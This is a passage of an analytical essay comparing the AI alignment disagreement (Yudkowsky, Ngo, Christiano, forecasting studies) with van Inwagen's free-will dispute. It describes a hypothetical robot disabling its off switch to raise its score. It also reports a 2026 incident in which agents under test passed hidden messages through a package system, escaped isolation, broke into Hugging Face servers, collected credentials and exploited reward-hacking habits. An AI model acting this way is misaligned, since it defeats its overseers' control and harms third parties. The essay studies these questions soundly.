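Of the possible checks, independent arrival at the same conclusion comes closest to supporting van Inwagen. Carl Ginet published a similar argument in "Might We Have No Choice?" (1966), months after van Inwagen's conversation with Myles Brand. Roderick Chisholm, Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach were also incompatibilists at the time. But not all of van Inwagen's allies were independent of him. Richard Taylor officially supervised his doctoral thesis, and van Inwagen's *The incompatibility of free will and determinism* (1975) acknowledges help from both Taylor and Ginet. Ginet's argument is still some evidence that van Inwagen's conviction was not a peculiarity of his brain. But Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and G. E. Moore, who wrote over a span of nearly three centuries and had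 very different philosophies, all came to the opposite conclusion, and their agreement is the same kind of evidence for Lewis.

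## Claims of special insight into the difficulty of AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system, even a very capable one, to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about whether alignment will fail by default, meaning if developers use roughly their present methods to build systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, argued on Overcoming Bias that people should not trust an insight they can't communicate until they know where it comes from. He has since said more than once that he understands something about alignment that able critics miss, and that he has not managed to communicate it.

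The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a fairly careful statement of his thesis, *AGI Ruin*, last updated in 2025. In it, he says he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if its values weren't perfect. He thinks the problem can be solved, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook of simple, reliable methods from a hundred years in the future. He worries that they will have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, because a failure with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

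When a pessimist says that his critics don't get it, he may mean that they understand his argument but reject it. He may mean that they lack a skill that takes practice, such as finding flaws in a design. Or he may mean that he sees a truth he cannot communicate to them. Only the last claim resembles van Inwagen's, and Yudkowsky makes the other two much more often in his writings.

### Security mindset

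Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) compares alignment to computer security. It is a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional who speaks for Yudkowsky. Coral divides "security mindset", a term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, into two parts. The easier part, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks on a system and blocking them. The harder part is noticing which assumptions the system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

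Her main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the password file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, but an attacker who can read the whole disk then gets both. A programmer with the harder skill stores only the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse. The computer can still check a password by applying the function to it, and an attacker who reads the file doesn't learn the passwords.

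Coral warns that this way of thinking is "not entirely effable" and that Amber may not get it even after an explanation. But she denies that it is untrainable genius. She compares it to programming, which some people pick up at five and others struggle with at twenty-five, though practice helps them all. Teachers have exercises for the easier part. One professor had students write out the first 100 digits of pi in an exam, so that they had to find a way to cheat. For the harder part, Coral can only suggest writing down the factual assumptions behind one's belief that a system is safe, and asking whether one really believes them. Amber tries this and immediately gets it wrong, and Coral admits that her advice left out everything a person would need to follow it.

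So Yudkowsky thinks the skill is hard, but not impossible, to teach. The password example also shows that a person can lack the skill and still appreciate its results. Amber sees at once that the one-way function is a clever solution, although she wouldn't have thought of it and doubts it took a special kind of thinking. Similarly, van Inwagen recognized the coin as a counterexample to Beta once McKay and Johnson had described it.

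Amber asks how Coral knows that she has the skill and isn't overrating herself. Coral replies that anxious people may fail to develop a talent they have, and that overconfident people will carry on whatever anyone else decides. This may be good advice about self-doubt, but it gives Amber no reason to believe Coral. A real security professional could point to systems that attackers had tried and failed to break, but that answer is much harder to give about AI. In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral treats the skill as most important for very new kinds of system, whose builders have to invent their own best practices. People have had the least chance to find out who has the skill with such systems.

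Yudkowsky defended relying on one's own judgment more generally in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which argues against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should hardly ever expect to do better than the experts. He argues that people should instead ask whether the experts in each field have good incentives to find the right answer, and should learn how far to trust themselves by making predictions and placing bets. Like van Inwagen, he denies that disagreement by itself obliges anyone to give up a view. But he doesn't appeal to a private insight, and his advice about bets is a version of the track record check, although nobody can build up a record on whether the first critical try will succeed.

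### Why a capable system might resist correction

In September 2021, Yudkowsky tried at length to convey what he sees. He and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, exchanged messages for several hours on each of two days while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. In the published transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky asks readers not to describe any one point as his main argument, because different people get stuck in different places. Much of the conversation, though, concerns what he calls consequentialism, by which he means selecting outputs for their results. A consequentialist system in effect searches through possible actions for one whose results score highly.

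Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. It will succeed 95 percent of the time unless its owner switches it off, and there is a 20 percent chance that she will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Disabling the switch first takes a moment and lowers its chance of success to 94 percent, but raises its expected score to 0.94, so it disables the switch. Being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, so the robot doesn't need to fear death or resent its owner to do this.

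An obvious remedy, giving the robot points for being switched off, does not reliably work. If it gets 1 point, it will try to get itself switched off, because disabling the switch is worth only 0.95. If it gets half a point, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so it still scores higher by disabling the switch. With exactly 0.95 points, it leaves the switch alone. But if it spills the milk and its chance of success falls by half, it will try to get itself switched off, and it never gains anything by repairing a broken switch. Researchers at MIRI looked for a coherent formula for a system that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown, but did not find one.

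The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats their attempts to stop it as evidence. Suppose the AI estimates that a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20 percent chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan regardless has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, leaving her an off switch has an expected value of 0.8, so the AI has reason to let her keep it. Yudkowsky objects that this works only while the AI still has something to learn from her. After that, it learns nothing new from seeing her reach for the switch. If it is wrong about what she wants, it will resist her when she most needs to correct it.

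Developers don't usually write a goal like the robot's into the systems they train, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect training to produce consequentialism. He compares the problem to training a system to drive red cars. A system that drives them very well will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted this, because the tasks have too much in common. He thinks hard tasks such as inventing a new technology also share a core, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen result in a complicated world. A system that learns this core by working on machines could apply it to the people who control its switch.

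Yudkowsky sometimes asks people to forget about minds and imagine a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever output will lead to more paperclips. If its builders would turn it off, and some output would lead to their deaths and more paperclips, the machine may produce that output without wishing anyone harm. The danger comes from how the world works and how powerful the search is. He first thought of this while writing a story about time travel. Human intelligence and evolution had already given him two examples of powerful searches, but he says he grasped the general idea only with this third one.

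### What Yudkowsky thought was missing

All of this fits into a few paragraphs, and a reader can follow it without special talent. But Yudkowsky says he can't teach people by talking to recognize the same structure in designs that look different. He compares his listeners to people trying to build perpetual motion machines who, when he argues them out of one design, return with a more complicated one whose flaw is harder to follow. He also recalls Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that a certain kind of material polarizes the light it reflects but didn't realize that this applied to sunlight on water.

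His explanation is that people need to do homework exercises, and that he needed fewer because he has extra mathematical talent. He adds that he hasn't worked out which exercises to set. Near the end of the second conversation, he says that an AI able to design very small machines would by default be good at manipulating people too. He isn't sure he can explain how he knows this, because his listeners don't carry the point over from one example to the next. This is the closest he comes in the conversation to van Inwagen's claim, but he is saying only that he hasn't yet managed to convey his insight. He thinks others would see what he sees if they did enough of the right exercises, and he was already working with another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, on a way to explain the intuitions.

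The exercises would be a version of the training check. The comparison with perpetual motion, however, assumes the point in dispute. Physicists can reject a new machine without finding its flaw because a vast number of experiments support the conservation of energy. Yudkowsky could dismiss a new alignment proposal in the same way if he had an equally well-tested law about powerful searches, but Ngo doubted that he had one.

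Yudkowsky also tried to persuade people who couldn't see the structure. He argued that a person who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will predictably overestimate how easily an AI could have one without the other. If Ngo expects that a deeper understanding of intelligence would make him more pessimistic, he should be more pessimistic already. This is right, but how much more pessimistic he should be depends on how likely he thinks the structure is to exist. Suppose he gives it a probability of 30 percent, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent if it exists and 20 percent if it doesn't. His overall estimate should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 percent. Yudkowsky can't raise his estimate to 90 percent without first convincing him that the structure is real.

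Ngo pointed out an opposite bias, that we tend to lump different human abilities together until we know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that every thinking creature can both see and hear.

### What Ngo understood and what he disputed

Ngo did better than Yudkowsky on the test of restating the other side's view. He wrote several summaries of Yudkowsky's position during the exchange, and Yudkowsky mostly corrected how strongly Ngo had put his claims. Yudkowsky had said that people were not on course to succeed at alignment, not that it would certainly fail, and that the first AIs able to solve hard problems were likely to search in a general way, not that every possible one must. Soares thought that the last of these summaries seemed good. When Ngo asked for a summary of his own position, Yudkowsky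 replied that he wasn't sure he could give one that wasn't a caricature.

Yudkowsky could reply that Ngo's questions showed what Ngo was missing. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, and Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". He said that a useful plan is already a path to some result, whether the system or a person carries it out. Ngo then distinguished a system that writes plans for imagined situations from one that pursues goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky granted that the distinction was coherent and that the first system might be somewhat safer. But he said it would become the dangerous kind, with no internal change, if someone gave it the real world as its imagined situation. Each man learned something about the other's view through ordinary objection and reply.

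Ngo's remaining objections mostly concerned what training is likely to produce. He thought that people seek power largely because evolution shaped them in harsh, competitive surroundings, and that a system trained to answer questions might understand the world better than we do but have much less drive to change it. He also thought this drive could come in degrees. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few days might do them brilliantly but lose track of its aims over a month, because it had never needed a long memory. He saw no reason training couldn't make something like obedience as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that optimizing hard for one goal tends to produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with that goal. Evolution selected people for having descendants, for example, but few people try to have as many as possible.

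They also disagreed about which tasks matter. Yudkowsky thinks that somebody will have to use AI for a *pivotal act*, something powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He accepted that a system might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous, and said that if a proof could save the world, he would immediately work on that instead. But he couldn't think of a safe task that would be enough. Ngo hoped that AI would make breakthroughs in alignment research before it became dangerous, and complained that talk of pivotal acts assumes doom from the start. This disagreement is as much about technology and politics as about consequentialism, so even a perfect grasp of consequentialism might not have ended it.

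Later in September, Ngo set out more of his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had met several of its grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. In a further conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's claim that Yudkowsky had made related mistakes about self-improving AI and consequentialism. Neither persuaded the other. But the Alignment Newsletter (2022) presented Yudkowsky's argument as a numbered series of steps, so at least one outsider thought he had communicated an argument.

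### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky makes his strongest claims about his own abilities in the original version of his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 points. He says he noticed the difficulties of alignment without anyone arguing him into them, and he doubts that people who have to wait for someone else's argument will do real alignment work. He does not understand how the ability to notice such difficulties unprompted works, and writes, "I do not know how to train it into others". He suspects it is related to security mindset.

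This goes further than the 2017 essays, in which Coral at least suggested some exercises, but it stops short of calling the ability unteachable. More importantly, he can't pass on the ability to find the difficulties, but he had just written the difficulties themselves down for anyone to read. Van Inwagen had the reverse problem, since Lewis only needed to see that the premises of the Consequence Argument were true, not to be able to invent the argument.

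Yudkowsky treats the ability to produce an argument and the ability to judge one as the same when he says who counts as his peer. In his view, a peer would have been able to write the list in *AGI Ruin* from scratch without prompting, not just read it and agree. That may be a sensible test of whether someone will do original research, but it is a poor test of whether they can judge the result. Lewis, for example, found an ambiguity in the Consequence Argument that its inventor had missed. Yudkowsky's admission that some of his own analysis is certainly mistaken supports the same point, though he believes that finding the mistakes would take the same ability as writing the list.

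Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, replied two weeks later in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity. But he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn much about it beforehand. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because he expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a great deal.

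Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky relies too heavily on his own experience of failing to solve the problem. MIRI was a small group, and established fields routinely solve problems that it could not have solved. The more likely MIRI was to find a solution if one existed, the more its failure suggests that none exists. Suppose the odds are even that there is a workable formula for an AI that accepts correction. If MIRI had only a 20 percent chance of finding it, its failure lowers the probability that one exists to 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. Outsiders who don't share Yudkowsky's high opinion of MIRI's abilities will therefore reasonably infer less from its failure than he does.

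Christiano also denied that only Yudkowsky could have written such a list. He pointed to a report by his own organization, the Alignment Research Center, which he said described at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity. About half overlapped with Yudkowsky's, and he considered the rest at least as important. If he is right, other people had noticed problems like these and reached a less desperate conclusion about them. This kind of independent discovery would support the claim that the difficulties are real much more than the claim that they are nearly certain to be fatal.

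### From the list to the book

In the revised version of the essay that MIRI published, Yudkowsky shortened the last part and removed the passages about who could have written the list and about the ability he couldn't train. He may still believe what they said, but he now argues almost entirely from reasons that a critic can examine. For example, to explain why accepting correction doesn't come naturally to a powerful planner, he compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules and then requiring it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer during training, but he would expect it to fail on new problems far from those it had seen. He still holds that the field of AI safety can't tell real progress from the appearance of it, which would make the field's disagreement with him easy to discount.

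Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design what goes on inside them, so a system will end up with aims nobody chose. In one of their examples, evolution gave us a taste for energy-rich food, and we invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They also compare alignment to building space probes and nuclear reactors and to securing computers, all areas where skilled engineers have failed at problems they understood much better. In effect, they explain the reasons for having a security mindset in a way that readers without one can follow.

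Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review, "More Was Possible" (2025), that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in what AI can do, and that the book does little to defend this assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint, and thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't require a jump. He argued that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time when AI systems could take over if they tried, and nobody will have been able to test them in that situation.

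Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the first critical try. But it does affect how much people will know when they get there, because it makes the last safe system more like the first dangerous one. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed in 2022 about how informative the earlier systems would be. The critics understood this step and said why they rejected it, and the defenders replied with further reasons, so on this point there is no need to suppose that either side has an insight it can't share.

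### Practical insight among the optimists

Optimists rely on unexplained intuitions as well. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo said he had a fairly strong prior that an AI would not learn to model itself unless training pushed it hard in that direction, but he wasn't sure how to argue for this. Later he had an intuition that a plan could have a cooperative part and an adversarial part, and that training could make the adversarial part much smaller than the cooperative one, but he admitted he had trouble describing it. Nobody on either side treated this as a claim to special insight, perhaps because Ngo presented his intuitions tentatively and didn't suggest that Yudkowsky lacked the talent to share them.

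Other optimists appeal to experience. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check a powerful AI's proposals well enough to use them safely, since they would not understand all of a plan's effects. Christiano replied that this doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking a solution is nearly always much easier than finding one. A researcher may have a strong sense of this that would be hard to put into an argument. But Christiano states the generalization openly, and anyone can look for exceptions. An obvious exception is a proposal from someone who is cleverer than the person checking it and wants to deceive him, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

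Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, makes the clearest appeal to a feel for trained models in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (2023). Pope thinks that security mindset is a poor guide to machine learning because neural networks don't behave like ordinary engineered systems. For example, changing the order of some of a language model's layers may do surprisingly little damage, whereas an engineer would expect a rocket with rearranged parts to explode. On this view, Yudkowsky's intuitions reflect real expertise, but in a different kind of system. Pope supports his view with published experiments, so a reader who has never trained a network can still check his claims.

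Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose argued in "AI is easy to control" that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over a person, because they can inspect and change every number inside it and retrain it as often as they like. Yudkowsky answers, in MIRI's version of his essay, that people can read the numbers without knowing what the system is planning. Both claims can be true, and the question is how much control developers can get from numbers they only partly understand.

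Someone who trains models every day gets fast feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's standards their feel for the models is probably a genuine skill within its range. But Ramanujan's sense of the prime numbers was also excellent for all the numbers he could check. Practitioners can't tell from their experience with trained networks whether it carries over to systems that could defeat their developers. Yudkowsky has the same difficulty, since he has never had feedback from such a system either. His confidence that the practitioners' experience won't carry over rests on his theory of how powerful searches work.

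## How far the alignment dispute resembles the free will dispute

Van Inwagen guessed that he had an incommunicable insight only after the ordinary explanations of his disagreement with Lewis about free will had failed. Lewis was at least his peer and knew every argument, and no experiment could show which of them was right. The alignment dispute has many more participants, who know different things and have often not heard one another's full arguments. The dispute is also partly about what will happen, so events may provide evidence for or against each side.

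### Who has heard the arguments

Many AI experts are far from full disclosure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Yet 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of the idea, and just 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) More respondents, 47 percent, said they knew the alignment problem in general well or fairly well.

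People who knew less about the research also tended to worry less about AI risk. Field asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the idea, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that much skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. If so, we can explain that skepticism without an incommunicable insight, because the pessimists have read research that the skeptics haven't.

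The survey gives this explanation only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People may also read about alignment because they are already worried. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship for people working on AI safety. A person can also have the idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, many more than knew the term.

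Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions barely changed. But the reading took less than five minutes, whereas van Inwagen and Lewis had years to consider each other's arguments about free will.

### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides much more time in a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

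Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. To check, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

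Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among skeptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

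Rosenberg and colleagues asked skeptics and concerned participants for the best arguments on each side, and both groups showed that they understood the other's. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments should not count for much without real examples. The concerned participants gave nearly the same arguments for the skeptical side. The skeptics could explain why alignment might be hard, why instrumental convergence would be dangerous, and why companies might be careless.

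This is about as close as anyone has come to reproducing van Inwagen's situation with Lewis in a dispute about AI. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain the opinions of many people in Field's survey, but it can't explain why these participants still disagreed. Some participants did complain that the other group misunderstood them, however, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding, beyond being able to summarize an argument, that takes longer to reach. A pessimist could say that the skeptics never reached it, and a skeptic could equally say that the concerned group never fully grasped how often long chains of plausible reasoning about the future turn out to be wrong.

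The project also did not test Yudkowsky's claim to understand something his critics miss. The organizers gave the skeptics a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and related material as background reading, and the concerned participants were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Suppose someone like him put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent, which is odds of 19 to 1. The concerned group's initial median of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, so his odds would be 57 times theirs. The concerned participants knew the subject and took the danger very seriously, so unfamiliarity with the problem is unlikely to explain the difference.

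### What kept the groups apart

Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether the groups expected different things in the near future. They and the participants proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

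The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance. But the organizers also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, and the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics.

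Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and how hard it would be to kill everyone, rather than whether alignment is difficult. Even if Yudkowsky could make the skeptics understand perfectly how a powerful search for results resists correction, they might still think society would have centuries to deal with it.

The groups also started from different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know how much of the disagreement comes from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to articulate, or from influences unrelated to evidence.

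The difference between these worldviews resembles the one between van Inwagen and Lewis, because each side can state its starting point in a sentence and the other can understand it without finding it compelling. But this gives neither side an advantage. The skeptics' sense that the world changes slowly is as hard to pass on as the concerned group's sense that it might change quickly, and if being hard to pass on were a mark of insight, both groups would have insight.

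Karger and colleagues give a less flattering explanation of the earlier deadlock. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit if those participants had a real insight about only the long run.

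Scientists also often fail to agree when they collaborate with their opponents and can run experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and about 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. So two groups chosen for their strong disagreement can still disagree after eight weeks without either having a special insight.

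### Peers with different skills

Van Inwagen and Lewis were trained in the same discipline and would have agreed about what makes someone good at it, but people in the alignment dispute disagree about which skills matter. A superforecaster has a record of accurate predictions, but mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within a couple of years. In one large comparison, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. A safety researcher has spent longer on the arguments about AI, but an engineer may know much more about how today's systems behave. In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew more than the others about alignment and somewhat less about standard machine learning.

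Some skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were frank about the limits of their technical knowledge. On a question about the future price of computing power, one said it was completely outside his area and invited corrections. But knowing the technical details doesn't make someone good at estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, and someone who is excellent at estimating probabilities for elections and wars may be no good at it for AI.

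In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, in 2035, and the specialists predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both predictions were too late, though the specialists were closer. One question can't show much about either group's forecasting ability, especially their ability to predict extinction.

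Each side can give reasons for thinking itself better qualified, but neither has a record on the kind of question that divides them. It was hard to compare how good van Inwagen and Lewis were at the same thing. In the alignment dispute, it is also unclear which abilities to compare, and opinions about that often depend on opinions about AI. Someone who expects powerful systems to be unlike anything before them will naturally give less weight to a forecaster's past successes.

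### What newcomers learn in an hour

If a speaker could convey an insight to most of an audience in an evening, it would not be incommunicable. In March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

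Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. Their average estimate rose by about 12 percentage points. The effect shrank as familiarity increased. Among the ten self-described experts, no estimates rose and two fell.

These results fit Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity keeps some people from worrying, but also raise a difficulty for it. Before the event, the people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than the others, and afterwards they were on average less worried than the newcomers. Perhaps Soares told the experts nothing they hadn't already taken into account, or perhaps they knew good replies that the newcomers hadn't heard. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated some of Kestin's points, such as the possibility that language models are easier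 to align because they learn from human writing.

The study is too small, and its audience too unusual, to show which of these explanations is right. Attendees were already worried: their median estimate was around 50 percent, while the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the researchers, although the survey was anonymous and the paper describes its limits openly.

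More importantly, the survey measured opinions, not the skill Yudkowsky says he can't teach, which is seeing the same difficulty in a design that looks new. To test for that skill, a teacher would need to train students with exercises and then show them unfamiliar alignment proposals whose flaws other researchers had already demonstrated. If the students found more of the flaws than equally able people without the training, and didn't also report flaws in sound proposals, they would have learned something real. A newcomer who leaves a lecture more worried may have learned to see the problem, or may just have heard one side argued well. The newcomers at Harvard also became more confident in their estimates than anyone else did, which could happen in either case.

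Van Inwagen also persuaded many readers, but he could not test them this way on new premises about ability, because nobody has an independent list of the right answers.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano once turned part of their disagreement into a prediction. In November 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16. Early the next year, Christiano recorded the figures in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with what he would conclude from each result. No money was involved. Yudkowsky didn't raise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16 percent.

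In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports that the company said the model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. According to a comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

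Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favors him by a factor of two, which Christiano had agreed beforehand to count as one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought that outcome more likely.

Someone who had considered the two equally reliable and knew nothing else about them might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano originally suggested this weighting but then moved it to a footnote. He agreed with a critic that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the Olympiad for one result to matter that much. The critic would have changed the weights by only about 5 percent.

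Another person in the discussion gave a probability of 30 percent. When asked for their reasoning, they said they didn't really have any, just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Their guess beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as his beat Christiano's. It may have reflected a good sense of the field, or it may have been luck, since somebody in any large group will guess high. We can't tell which from one success, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's success.

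The forecast was also about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not whether an AI would do what its developers intended. Christiano said it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. But the forecast has some indirect bearing on alignment. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30 to 50 percent, and a sudden takeoff would leave researchers less time to learn about alignment from weaker systems, as he hopes they will.

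A longer series of forecasts could in principle show much more. If each result doubled the odds, as this one did, about seven in a row would turn even odds into 100 to 1, since 2⁷ is 128. But Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even the first suitable forecast. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make some very surprising predictions, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. They discussed betting on rapid economic growth, which Christiano thought more likely than Yudkowsky did, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was too close for the growth to happen.

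### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems did something much closer to what the alignment dispute is about. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and mostly from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left messages for each other in a system for distributing software packages and used the same system to reach the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material related to their test.

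No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but then weighed this against reaching the goal. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to expect something like this, since the restrictions were an obstacle to the agents' goal. The incident also fits his claim that abilities learned for one purpose carry over to others. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together through approved channels, and believes this training led other agents to communicate through unapproved ones. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which looks much like instrumental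 convergence.

But OpenAI also found more specific causes. During training, some agents had cheated by probing the systems around them and had been rewarded for it. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents had no good way to give up. Many already had the answer to their task, but had read online that the scoring would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. An optimist can say that these are mistakes in training and test design, which OpenAI found within weeks and can correct.

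Christiano's view also fits the incident well. He too takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, so he had no reason to expect present systems to be well behaved, and he expects researchers to learn a lot from their failures. OpenAI did learn a lot from this one, and says it is changing its training, monitoring and security as a result. But a team at the company had seen some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, and the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how important that activity was. So the incident supports Christiano's hope that researchers can learn from such systems, but also the worry that they may not learn in time.

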